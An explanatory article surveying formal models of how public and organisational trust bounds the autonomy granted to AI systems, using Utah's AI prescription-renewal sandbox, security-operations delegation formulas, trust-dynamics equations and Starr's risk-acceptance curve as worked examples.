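# Formal models of how public trust limits the autonomy society grants to AI systems

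## Trust, autonomy and who grants it

How much an AI system does on its own depends on both its abilities and what people let it do. Users, organisations and governments decide how far a system may act without human approval, and many writers on AI policy hold that public trust sets the limit on what these groups allow. Researchers have expressed all or part of this claim in equations, games and simulations, drawing on security engineering, risk analysis, political economy, game theory and the study of how opinions spread. No single equation is generally accepted. Several of the models include trust but have no variable for autonomy, so readers have to work out for themselves how the two are related.

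### An AI that renews prescriptions

In medicine, for example, US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Since January 2026, however, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot called Doctronic. Patients prove their identity, photograph an old label or the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. If nothing looks wrong, the system can send the renewal to a pharmacy. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah allowed this through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which state officials suspend particular rules for a limited test.

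The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) loosens human control in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The system may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

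In the autumn Utah went further and let a system from another company, Nolla Health, write first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar loosening of physician review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued in a second stage of 500 patients, and then checks a weekly sample.

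### Trust and the words near it

Psychologists mostly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, expecting it to act as needed. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, add that the willingness holds "even without monitoring". Some game-theoretic models define trust solely as checking less often. A patient who takes her renewed prescription without calling her doctor trusts in the psychologists' sense, provided that an error could hurt her. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make risk a precondition of trust, so the truster must see that a bad outcome is possible and care whether it happens.

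Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust is always trust that a particular "contract", meaning any written or implied commitment, will hold. A patient might trust Doctronic to catch a dangerous drug interaction but not to keep her records private. Asking people in a survey whether they "trust AI" therefore leaves out what matters most for permission, which is what they trust it to do. Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust, a belief that the system may act against one's interests, from having no belief about it, and a low score can mean either.

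Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness and stresses that engineers can build only the actual kind. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, but patients may still think it unsafe, or may trust a less accurate system because its manner is reassuring.

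Delegation means handing a task or decision to the system, with or without later checks. Acceptance means being willing to use the system or tolerate its use, and it can exist without any trust. A patient with no doctor nearby may accept a prescription renewal from an AI because they would otherwise run out of pills. Everett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that what people say about trust does not always match what they do. People say they trust a system and then do not use it, especially when they see high risk. People who rate AI moral advisers as less trustworthy than human ones still shift their judgements about as much on advice from either. A model that derives trust from use, or use from trust, therefore needs a further assumption.

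Public trust is trust across a whole population, including people who never chose to use the system. It may not be trust in a machine. Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but trust only other people, and Krueger and colleagues note that it is unclear whether people who rate their trust in an AI are thinking of the system, its maker, or both. Trust in the organizations that build, run or oversee AI is called institutional trust.

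### Five levels of autonomy

The other half of the claim concerns autonomy, which is how much a system decides and does without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) by the role they leave to the user. The right-hand column below applies these levels to prescribing, with a doctor as the user.

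| Level | User's role | What the agent does | A prescribing system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; the user plans and decides | Summarises the patient's history when the doctor asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over any task | Checks drug interactions while the doctor interviews the patient |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works alone, and asks for advice and preferences along the way | Works up the case and asks the doctor which option suits this patient |
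| 4 | Approver | Turns to the user only when stuck or before a consequential action | Prepares the renewal; the doctor approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Observer | Takes no input; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | Issues renewals; the doctor can read the log or shut the system down |

The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a narrow task, such as doing sums all day. Doctronic fits the claim well, because the agreement moves physicians from prior approval to occasional sampling while keeping the same kind of system and the same list of drugs.

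The paper separates autonomy from capability less clearly in its proposed measurement. To find an agent's level, it suggests running the agent on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement step by step until the agent passes an accuracy threshold. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability, but a developer may well require approvals that the agent could do without. Questions of trust depend on what is required rather than what the agent needs, so permitted autonomy, written A from here on, means the autonomy that a user, organisation or government allows, which may be less than the system could manage.

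*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* comes close to this idea with its "autonomy certificates". A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, would test an agent and certify the maximum level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and setting. A new tool or setting would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. The certificate sets a ceiling on A, but that ceiling depends on evidence about the agent's behaviour rather than on anyone's trust.

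Five levels are also rather coarse. Doctronic's first phase is at level 4. Its third is close to level 5 but does not reach it, because the system must refer difficult cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request one. The whole dispute in Utah is therefore between two adjacent levels. One could instead measure A as the share of renewals that take effect before a human reviews them, which is zero in the first phase and nearly everything the AI approves in the other two. However, that measure does not distinguish between reviewing every case afterwards and reviewing one in twenty.

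### Three grantors

In Utah, several parties had to agree to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Patients grant it autonomy by consenting, and can withdraw that autonomy at any point by asking for a human physician. Organisations grant autonomy too. The company decides which cases its system escalates, and a pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a physician. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state's AI office cannot issue a waiver alone, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the agency that regulates the industry must take part. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which agreed not to enforce specified licensing rules. A state waiver does not change federal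 law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Since each grantor can refuse, the autonomy a system ends up with is roughly the smallest of the three grants:

A = min(A_user, A_organisation, A_state)

The formula is only approximate, because individuals sometimes use tools that no authority has approved. But it shows why the claim that "public trust limits autonomy" is incomplete unless it specifies who grants the autonomy. For example, patients may want to use a medical AI system that licensing law still prohibits, or avoid one that has received a waiver.

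It also shows why some distrust has no effect. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed. The state declined. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The signatories clearly distrusted the arrangement, but they had no power to withhold the system's autonomy.

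### From public trust to permission

The public as a whole grants nothing directly. Its trust has to reach one of the grantors, and there are at least four routes.

The shortest route is buying or refusing to buy. A patient who distrusts the chatbot goes to her doctor, and if enough patients do the same, the company goes out of business. Demand is a poor measure of trust, though. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, according to figures relayed by Nonalgorithmic, but the people who stayed away may have distrusted it, liked their doctor, or never heard of it. The AI completed fewer than 600 of those requests, so the autonomy a government permits can go largely unused.

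Voters influence the state's decisions about AI only indirectly. In Utah, voters elect the legislature, which created the AI office in 2024 and gave it the power to arrange waivers. The office then made an agreement with one company. A voter who dislikes that agreement has to weigh it against every other issue when choosing a legislator. This process can expand AI autonomy as well as restrict it. Lawmakers in several states, including Iowa and Idaho, have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services.

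Lawsuits work differently because one injured person can file one without majority support. The Utah agreement preserves all legal remedies for anyone the system harms. It also requires Doctronic to protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from its work. A lawsuit would therefore make autonomy more expensive for the company but leave the state, which granted that autonomy, mostly unaffected.

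Finally, regulators may anticipate a backlash and limit autonomy before anyone protests. Utah's office is well placed to do this because it takes complaints from users, gets monthly reports, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But anticipation is very hard to observe, since a regulator who does it well sees no protest, and caution about safety would look the same from outside. Utah's officials give safety reasons for their decisions. Each new phase depends on consistent safety in the previous one, which is evidence of trustworthiness. Patients' satisfaction becomes a benchmark only in the third phase, after physicians have stopped reviewing every case, and no benchmark covers residents who never use the service.

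### The general claim and three readings of it

In symbols, the claim that trust limits autonomy is

A ≤ g(T, S)

where A is permitted autonomy, T is trust, and S is the stakes, meaning how much harm an error could do. The function g gives the most autonomy that a given amount of trust will support. It rises with T, or at least never falls, and it declines as S grows. This is notation for comparing models and not a published law.

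Neither S nor T is a simple input. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic in effect makes an argument about S, that a routine refill is a lower-risk encounter and so can have lighter regulatory scrutiny. The Utah Medical Licensing Board disagrees, arguing that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who go without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The list of drugs gives some support to both positions, since it ranges from hay fever tablets to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A single number for T can hide a difference between trust in a system's competence and trust in its morals. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could outperform soldiers but which people distrust, largely because they see them as less moral.

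The inequality is one of three things people might mean when they say autonomy depends on trust. Suppose the share of people who trust a prescribing AI rises from 30% to 60% while the stakes stay the same.

On a proportional reading, A = kT/S for some constant k, so permitted autonomy (A) should rise in proportion to trust (T) if S stays fixed. Doubling trust, for example, should double permitted autonomy. A large change in trust with no change in what people permit would count against this reading.

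If trust sets an upper limit on autonomy, the inequality holds as written. More trust raises the limit, but autonomy may stay where it is because the system is not good enough or because nobody wants it to be more autonomous. Cases of high trust and low autonomy are therefore consistent with an upper limit. A system with high autonomy, high stakes and low trust that keeps its permission for years would be evidence against one.

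On a threshold reading, autonomy stays low until trust passes a critical value, then jumps. This value is higher when the stakes are higher. If the threshold is 50%, a rise in trust from 30% to 45% has no effect on autonomy, but a rise from 30% to 60% produces the jump. It would be evidence against this reading if autonomy increased gradually with trust and many systems had intermediate levels of autonomy.

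A jump in autonomy does not by itself establish a threshold in trust. Utah's permission changes in steps, but the agreement ties those steps to the number of patients and to safety results, so they would look the same if public trust had never changed. The claim that trust sets an upper limit on autonomy is easy to protect from evidence. If a distrusted system acts freely, a defender can reply that the stakes must have been low, or that some other group's trust was what mattered. To test the claim, a researcher has to decide beforehand whose trust counts, what they are trusting the system to do, and how to measure the stakes.

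## Equations that calculate permitted autonomy from trust

The most explicit formula linking autonomy to trust comes from computer security. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. Its analysts may receive thousands of alerts a day, most of them false alarms, so they have good reason to let an AI system deal with some alone. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, calculate how much it should do alone as

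A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the system's autonomy, from 0 (analysts do everything) to 1 (the system acts alone). C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also between 0 and 1, determine how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket, which we can call D, measures how difficult and dangerous the task is. The second measures how far trust falls short of 1. Multiplying the two gives the autonomy that the team withholds.

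A companion equation defines human involvement as H = 1 − A, so any gain in autonomy is an equal loss of human involvement. This is too simple for some real arrangements, such as the second phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic. Renewals in that phase take effect without prior approval, but a physician still reviews every one, so autonomy and human involvement are both high.

If a task has complexity 0.6 and risk 0.8, and both weights are 0.5, then D = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The table below shows how autonomy then depends on trust. Its last column uses the paper's scale from level 0 (manual) to level 4 (fully autonomous), which differs from the five levels in the previous section.

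| Trust (T) | Autonomy (A) | Human involvement (H) | Level on the paper's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Level 2: the AI acts with human approval |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | None: level 2 ends at 0.6 and level 3 starts at 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Level 4: minimal human oversight |

Solving the formula for T gives the trust that a chosen level of autonomy requires, T = 1 − (1 − A)/D. Autonomy of 0.9 on this task requires trust of about 0.86. The same autonomy on an easier task, with D = 0.2, requires trust of only 0.5.

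The formula can be rewritten as A = (1 − D) + D·T, so autonomy rises linearly with trust, with slope D. Trust therefore matters more on harder tasks, but there is no value of T at which autonomy jumps. Autonomy isn't proportional to trust. If trust doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 on the task above, autonomy rises by about 40%, from 0.51 to 0.72. The formula also gives an exact value for A rather than a maximum. Deriving the inequality A ≤ g(T, S) from it requires treating D as the stakes and assuming that a team may grant less autonomy than the formula gives.

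### The formula at its edges

When T = 1, the second bracket is zero and A = 1 at any level of risk. A fully trusted system could therefore take a hospital's network offline without human approval. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohsin and colleagues keep humans in control of critical decisions, such as taking down a service or isolating systems across an enterprise, but the formula has no term for this rule. Anyone using the formula would need to add a cap on autonomy that depends on risk alone.

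With no trust, autonomy falls to 1 − D, which is still high for easy tasks. For example, blocking an internet address already known to be malicious might have complexity 0.1 and risk 0.2. With equal weights of 0.5, a system that nobody trusts would get autonomy of 0.85. This could be reasonable, since people may accept a tool without trusting it when little can go wrong, but it conflicts with the paper's own table of trust requirements. The table lists "High" trust for blocking a known malicious address, "Medium" for sorting phishing emails with human review, and "Low" for investigating an attack through a previously unknown flaw, presumably because the AI does so little of that work. The paper gives these requirements only in words, so it provides no numerical threshold to compare with T.

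The weights cause a different problem because each must lie between 0 and 1, but they do not have to add up to 1. If both equal 1, the task in the table has D = 1.4, and trust of 0.2 gives meaningless values for autonomy (−0.12) and human involvement (1.12).

Making the weights add up to 1 removes the negative values, but then D can never exceed 1, and A can never be lower than T. A trust score of 0.6 guarantees autonomy of at least 0.6, however dangerous the task is. Fully manual work (A = 0) is possible only when trust is zero and both complexity and risk are at their maximum. With these weights, the formula cannot describe a system that is well trusted but given little autonomy because its mistakes would be terrible, which is the case people usually have in mind when they say that trust limits autonomy.

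### What goes into T

Mohsin and colleagues describe trust as an analyst's confidence in the AI, and calculate it as

T = w₁E + w₂P + w₃(1 − U)

where E is how well the system explains itself, P is its performance history, U is its uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. Everything on the right-hand side is a property of the system. An analyst whose last AI tool missed a break-in and a colleague who has never had a bad experience would get the same T. In the terms used here, the equation measures trustworthiness, and the formula for A then treats the result as trust.

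Adding the parts together also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, raising the explanation score from 0.4 to 1.0 increases T by 0.2 and autonomy on the task in the table by 0.14, even if the system has become no more accurate. Psychologist Bonnie Muir considered this difficulty in 1994, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). She first wrote trust as a sum of three expectations, about persistence, competence and responsibility. She then proposed a version that also multiplied them together, so that the effect of expected competence on trust could depend on whether the operator also expected responsible behaviour.

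Mohsin and colleagues illustrated their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models. It helped defenders in war games set in a simulated port, where attackers tried to falsify depth-sensor readings and disrupt an iron ore conveyor belt and an autonomous train. Analysts began by checking everything CyberAlly flagged. As its record improved, they let it classify phishing emails with less checking, and eventually it handled some low-risk jobs by itself. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

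These results concern the assistant's usefulness and do not test the formula. The case study reports no values for T, C, R or the weights, so nobody can compare the autonomy analysts granted with what the formula predicts. Autonomy increased after trust grew, which fits the formula but would also fit any other rule under which people give a system more to do as they get used to it. The analysts also got better at wording their own queries, after having trouble with CyberAlly's at first.

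### From a team to a public

Mohsin and colleagues wrote their formula for teams, so applying it to the public is an extrapolation. Analysts on these teams see the system's work every day, know roughly how serious an error would be, and can reverse its decisions. Most members of the public have none of these advantages with an AI that prescribes drugs or assesses benefit claims.

A public also has no single T. Suppose half the population trusts a system at 0.9 and half at 0.1, and the task is the one in the table. Average trust of 0.5 gives autonomy of 0.65, but the trusting half would grant 0.93 and the distrusting half only 0.37. The number a government should use depends on whether it follows the average, the majority or whichever group can block the system, and the formula doesn't account for that choice. The risk score, R, is also harder to settle for a public than for a team, which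 can agree on it in a meeting. Doctronic and Utah's medical licensing board, for example, came to opposite views of the danger of the same prescription refills.

### Trust as a running tally

Even a team needs to get T from somewhere. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how people work with machines, had volunteers run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues recount, each volunteer completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Lee and Moray modelled the ratings with

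T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + k₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + k₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + noise

where t is the trial, P is the plant's output divided by its input, and F records whether a fault occurred. The constants k₁ and k₂ weight performance and faults, and the φ terms carry over effects from the previous trial. Because trust depends partly on its own last value, a fault still lowers it after the plant is working again. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why these influences should simply add up, and that it applies only where someone can define performance and faults as the experiment did.

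Some newer models instead keep a tally of successes and failures. Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, a paper for the automotive engineering society SAE, represent a driver's trust in an automated car as a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two parameters, here a and b. *Learning to Lie* (2025), a study of attacks on teams of people and AI, uses a simple version in which

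a = 1 + w_s·n_s and b = 1 + w_f·n_f

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and the weights w_s and w_f measure how strongly a person reacts to each. The mean of the distribution, a/(a + b), can serve as T.

Suppose a driver reacts twice as strongly to failures as to successes, so w_s = 1 and w_f = 2. After eight successes and one failure, a = 9 and b = 3, so trust is 9/12 = 0.75. Another success would raise it to 10/13, or 0.77, while another failure would lower it to 9/14, or 0.64. In Mohsin and colleagues' formula, again with D = 0.7, that failure would reduce autonomy from about 0.83 to 0.75, though neither paper combines the models this way.

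Wen and Mounir add forgetting, so that old experience counts for less, and drift, which lets trust move as conditions change. Forgetting matters most for systems with long records, because a safe record protects a system much less if people's memories are short. Without forgetting, a driver who has seen 100 successes and no failures has trust of 0.99, and one failure lowers it only to 0.97. If every past event instead loses a tenth of its weight each time a new one arrives, the 100 successes count for about ten, trust stands at 0.92, and one failure lowers it to 0.77. The one-tenth rate is an illustration, not an estimate from data.

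Wen and Mounir applied their model to simulated encounters between drivers and automated cars. It reproduced how over-trust builds up after repeated good outcomes and how trust declines after failures or warnings. The equations can therefore generate these patterns, but real drivers may behave differently. The model also has no variable for permitted autonomy. When trust crosses a threshold, the car issues an alert or explains its actions better to bring the driver's trust back in line with its abilities, but the amount of driving it may do stays the same.

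A Beta distribution has an advantage over a single score because it can represent the difference between having no opinion of a system and having a well-founded mixed one. With no evidence, a and b both equal 1 and average trust is 0.5. After many successes and equally many failures, average trust with equal weights is also 0.5, but the curve is much narrower. Using only the average loses this distinction and gives odd results. A system that nobody has ever seen would get T = 0.5 and, on the task in the table, autonomy of 0.65. A cautious organisation could instead use the lower end of the curve, so that a new system would start with little autonomy and gain more as evidence accumulated.

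The tally also covers only what people learn from watching the system. Psychologists distinguish this learned trust from dispositional trust, which people bring with them, and situational trust, which changes with conditions such as workload or weather. In *The Architecture of Trust*, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) built a three-layer mathematical model for people who work repeatedly with a robot and found strong correlations between situational and learned trust. This correlation makes it difficult to tell whether someone relies on a robot because of its record or because of the circumstances that day.

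### Trust minus self-confidence

The models in this section descend from one that Lee and Moray developed in their work with the pasteurisation plant. They found that operators' reliance on automatic control followed the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to use automation when trust was higher and to take over when self-confidence was higher. An operator with little trust in an automatic pump may still leave it on automatic control if they expect to do worse by hand.

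Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned this into a model of how reliance changes over time. Trust moves towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do:

T(n) = (1 − s)·T(n − 1) + s·B(n) + noise

B is the belief, n counts the steps and s sets how quickly trust adjusts to the belief. Self-confidence follows the same equation, with B replaced by the operator's belief about their own ability. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. When it rises above a threshold θ, the operator switches to automatic control, and when it falls below −θ, the operator returns to manual control. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

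An operator is using manual control, with self-confidence fixed at 0.6 and trust at 0.5, when she comes to believe that the automation's capability is 0.9. If s = 0.2, θ = 0.1 and there is no noise, her trust rises to 0.58, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.74 over four steps. She switches to automation at the fourth step, when her trust first exceeds her self-confidence by more than 0.1. She would switch back only if her trust fell below 0.5. This applies the threshold reading from the previous section to one person, since a gradual change in her trust produces a sudden change in use.

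Use could rise in proportion to trust across a population even if each person follows a threshold. Suppose everyone has the same trust T in a system, θ is close to zero, and self-confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone whose self-confidence is below T will use the system, so the share of people who use it equals T, and doubling trust doubles use. A smooth relationship between trust and use in survey data is therefore poor evidence against thresholds in individuals.

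Gao and Lee also distinguish automation that people can judge without using it from automation they can judge only by using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar works even when they ignore what it shows, but people have to turn on a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out how well it works. In the model, when operators leave the second kind of automation switched off, their belief drifts back to what they thought at the start. A low opinion can then last indefinitely, even if the machine has improved. The same could happen to an AI system that a government bans before anyone has tried it, though Gao and Lee were writing about individual operators.

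Some years before Gao and Lee, engineers were already trying to use trust to allocate work in real time. Raeth and Reising's US Air Force report, *Building the LeM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, combined trust and workload allocation for pilots, who have to accept an active decision aid during complex flight before it can help them.

Mohsin and colleagues' formula has no term equivalent to self-confidence, so it gives the same autonomy whether the analysts are fresh and expert or exhausted. But what people will hand over to an AI also depends on how good the alternative is. The patient in the previous section, for example, accepts a renewal from an AI because no doctor is nearby. A fuller equation for public permission would include what people expect to happen without the AI.

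### Delegation based on validated evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, builds the alternative into the equation. An organisation receives one recommendation from an AI and another from a reference process that it has already validated, and combines them:

final decision = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the authority the organisation delegates to the AI. Suppose the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares and the reference process recommends 40%. With α = 0.25, the fund puts in 50%.

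Dixon's policy sets α, the degree of authority delegated to the AI, by weighing the expected return against penalties for operational risk, human intervention, and the squared distance between the final decision and the reference recommendation. It also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, λ × α × BaR, where BaR stands for "Belief-at-Risk" and λ represents the organisation's caution. Because α multiplies this penalty, it is zero when the AI has no authority. The policy also accounts for how delegating more now affects what the organisation will know later.

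Belief-at-Risk is the product of three quantities:

BaR = uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss

Uncertainty is highest when the organisation considers every possible state of the world equally likely. Instability measures how much its beliefs have just changed. Suppose a fund has steadily put the chance of a market crisis at 10%, and a crisis would cost it 1 unit. Uncertainty is 0.47, instability is 0 and expected loss is 0.1, so BaR is about 0.05. An AI then reports a 79% chance of crisis. The fund combines this with its earlier belief using Bayes' rule and gets about 30%. Uncertainty rises to 0.88, instability to 0.15 and expected loss to 0.3, so BaR rises to about 0.30.

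To see the effect on authority, consider a single decision and ignore the operational-risk and intervention penalties. If full reliance on the AI would add an expected gain G, and full reliance would also incur a deviation penalty K, the organisation maximises

αG − αλ·BaR − α²K

The best level of authority is α = (G − λ·BaR)/(2K), kept between 0 and 1. With G = 0.4, K = 0.3 and λ = 1, authority falls from 0.59 to 0.16 when BaR rises from 0.05 to 0.30. This is a simplified version of Dixon's model, which chooses from a fixed list of actions and plans over many periods.

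Because BaR multiplies uncertainty by loss, it falls to zero if the fund becomes certain that a crisis has arrived, however large the loss. This penalty on delegation therefore disappears when conditions are worst, leaving only the other penalties to restrain the AI. Dixon notes that organisations could substitute another measure of risk, and this seems a good reason to do so.

This model has no variable for public trust or for anyone's feelings about the AI. Dixon argues that organisational trust should rest on external validation, meaning evidence from outside the AI about how well it performs, rather than on the AI's stated confidence. In one of the paper's theorems, changing only the stated confidence leaves delegated authority unchanged. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because stated confidence appears in neither the return nor the penalties. Leaving it out is a sensible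 design choice, but the theorem is not evidence about how organisations behave.

Dixon then replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs. Changing the AI's stated confidence left its authority at 0.761. Improving the quality of its evidence, with stated confidence held fixed, raised its authority from 0.262 to 0.761, as Dixon intended. But the fund's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, fell from 1.54 to −0.08 as the evidence improved. Dixon says the aim was to check the policy's behaviour, not to find a winning strategy, but an organisation that delegates to get better results would want to know why they got worse.

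Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules in simulations, including a fixed level of delegation and a rule modelled on US bank regulators' guidance. The policy ranked first when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was always poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the reference process did slightly better. These rankings use a score that rewards useful AI advice and penalises delegation under risk, much like the policy's own objective, so the policy's success partly reflects the choice of score. In the average ranking by Sharpe ratio, the policy only tied with a rule that delegates according to a confidence threshold.

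Translating α into permitted autonomy takes further assumptions. A fund can partly follow an AI's recommendation, but a prescription renewal is either approved or refused. For yes-or-no decisions like this, α would have to be read as the share of cases that the AI decides. Even then, α measures influence over decisions, and a person might still have to approve each one. Public distrust could raise λ if fear of a backlash made a company more cautious. In the market replay, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 reduced the AI's authority from 0.746 to 0.539. The model does not specify how much public distrust it would take to make a company raise λ that far.

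### Several kinds of autonomy at once

It may be a mistake to calculate autonomy as a single number. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) proposes a framework without equations that places a system on three separate scales: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how much the system does without human involvement), and accountability (who answers for the outcome). Many financial institutions, for example, let AI run much of the fraud-detection process but tightly limit what it can decide. On a single scale, such a system might look the same as one with moderate process autonomy and moderate decision authority.

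Position on each scale can change gradually in either direction, but Engin identifies points at which the old methods of oversight stop working. The four main "trust thresholds" are:

| Threshold | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People check every output | People check a sample |
| Process to outcome | Trust rests on understanding how the system works | Trust rests on tested results |
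| Information to authority | The system informs a human decision | The system decides within a defined area |
| Individual to collective | People assess one system | People assess a network of interacting systems |

Crossing θ in Gao and Lee's model causes an operator to hand over control, whereas crossing one of Engin's thresholds means that people need a different basis for trust, which they may not yet have. For example, a tax office might move from checking every automated decision to checking a sample because there are too many to read. The system's autonomy would then increase before people had a new basis for trusting it. Mohsin and colleagues' formula cannot represent this sequence because it only calculates autonomy from trust.

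Engin gives an example of distrust lowering autonomy. Several large online platforms moved towards moderation run mostly by AI, then brought back more human oversight after wrongly flagged content damaged people's trust. Engin says the direction of change depends on "whether stakeholders will sustain the trust that expanded AI authority requires", which is close to the claim that trust sets an upper limit. The example also suggests that a system can exceed the limit for a while before anyone enforces it, so a researcher looking at the platforms on a single day might have found high autonomy and falling trust together.

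One of Engin's three secondary thresholds, "institutional to public", concerns public trust. A system reaches it when it becomes so visible that the confidence of the organisation running it is no longer enough. A program that helps back-office staff assess welfare claims may need only their trust. Once it handles applications from citizens directly, Engin argues, the agency also needs public understanding, clear explanations and a way to appeal. On this view, public trust limits some systems but has little effect on others that are just as capable and risky, because few people know the others exist. None of the equations above has a variable for visibility, and Engin's framework does not quantify it either. Engin acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop validated measures for the three scales or track the thresholds in real deployments over time.

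## Models of how much risk a public accepts

The equations in the previous section describe operators and organisations that know the system they are using. The best-known attempt at an equation for a whole society concerns technology in general. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how many accidental deaths a society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumes that society has reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, accident records already show how much risk the public will accept, and researchers don't need to ask people.

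### Starr's cube

Starr compared death rates with benefits in two sets of data, one on miners' wages and one on activities such as flying, driving and using electricity. The accepted risk seemed to rise roughly with the third power of the benefit:

R = kB³

R is the risk of death that people accept, B is the benefit and k is a constant. Starr also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives. The constant k is therefore about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities.

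When a benefit doubles, the accepted risk rises eightfold (2³), so people will accept double the risk for only 26% more benefit. They will also accept 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity as from an involuntary one, the same increase that multiplying the benefit by ten would produce (10³). On these figures, a patient who chooses to renew a prescription through an AI would tolerate 1,000 times the risk that she would accept from an AI her hospital used without asking her.

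Starr's equation has no variable for autonomy, so applying it to autonomy requires an assumption about how the two are related. If each additional unit of autonomy, A, adds the same risk, c, then R = cA, and the public will tolerate autonomy only while A ≤ kB³/c. The limit would not take this form if a system became safer when people stopped interrupting it, which might happen in practice.

### Problems with the accident data

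Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tested Starr's cube relationship by fitting curves to his data. They got a different exponent for each data set.

| Data | Exponent on benefit | Accepted risk when the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times as high |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | 3.5 times as high |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | About 6 | About 64 times as high |
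| Mining, counting only pay for danger | About 1 | About twice as high |

The mining result changed because Starr had counted the whole wage as the benefit of taking the risk. Miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine, and Otway and Cohen put that basic wage at about $2 an hour. If one mine pays $2.50 and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3, total pay is only 20% higher at the second mine, so risk seems to rise with nearly the fourth power of the wage. But the pay for danger also doubles, from 50 cents to $1.

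The involuntary curve had even weaker support. It was based on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no assigned benefit. Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted the other three, but warned that with so few points, moving one could change the curve completely. The refitted voluntary and involuntary curves also cross, so the ratio between them is not fixed. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, a ratio of 1,000 at one level of benefit would fall to about 54 when the benefit doubled, and to about 3 when it doubled again.

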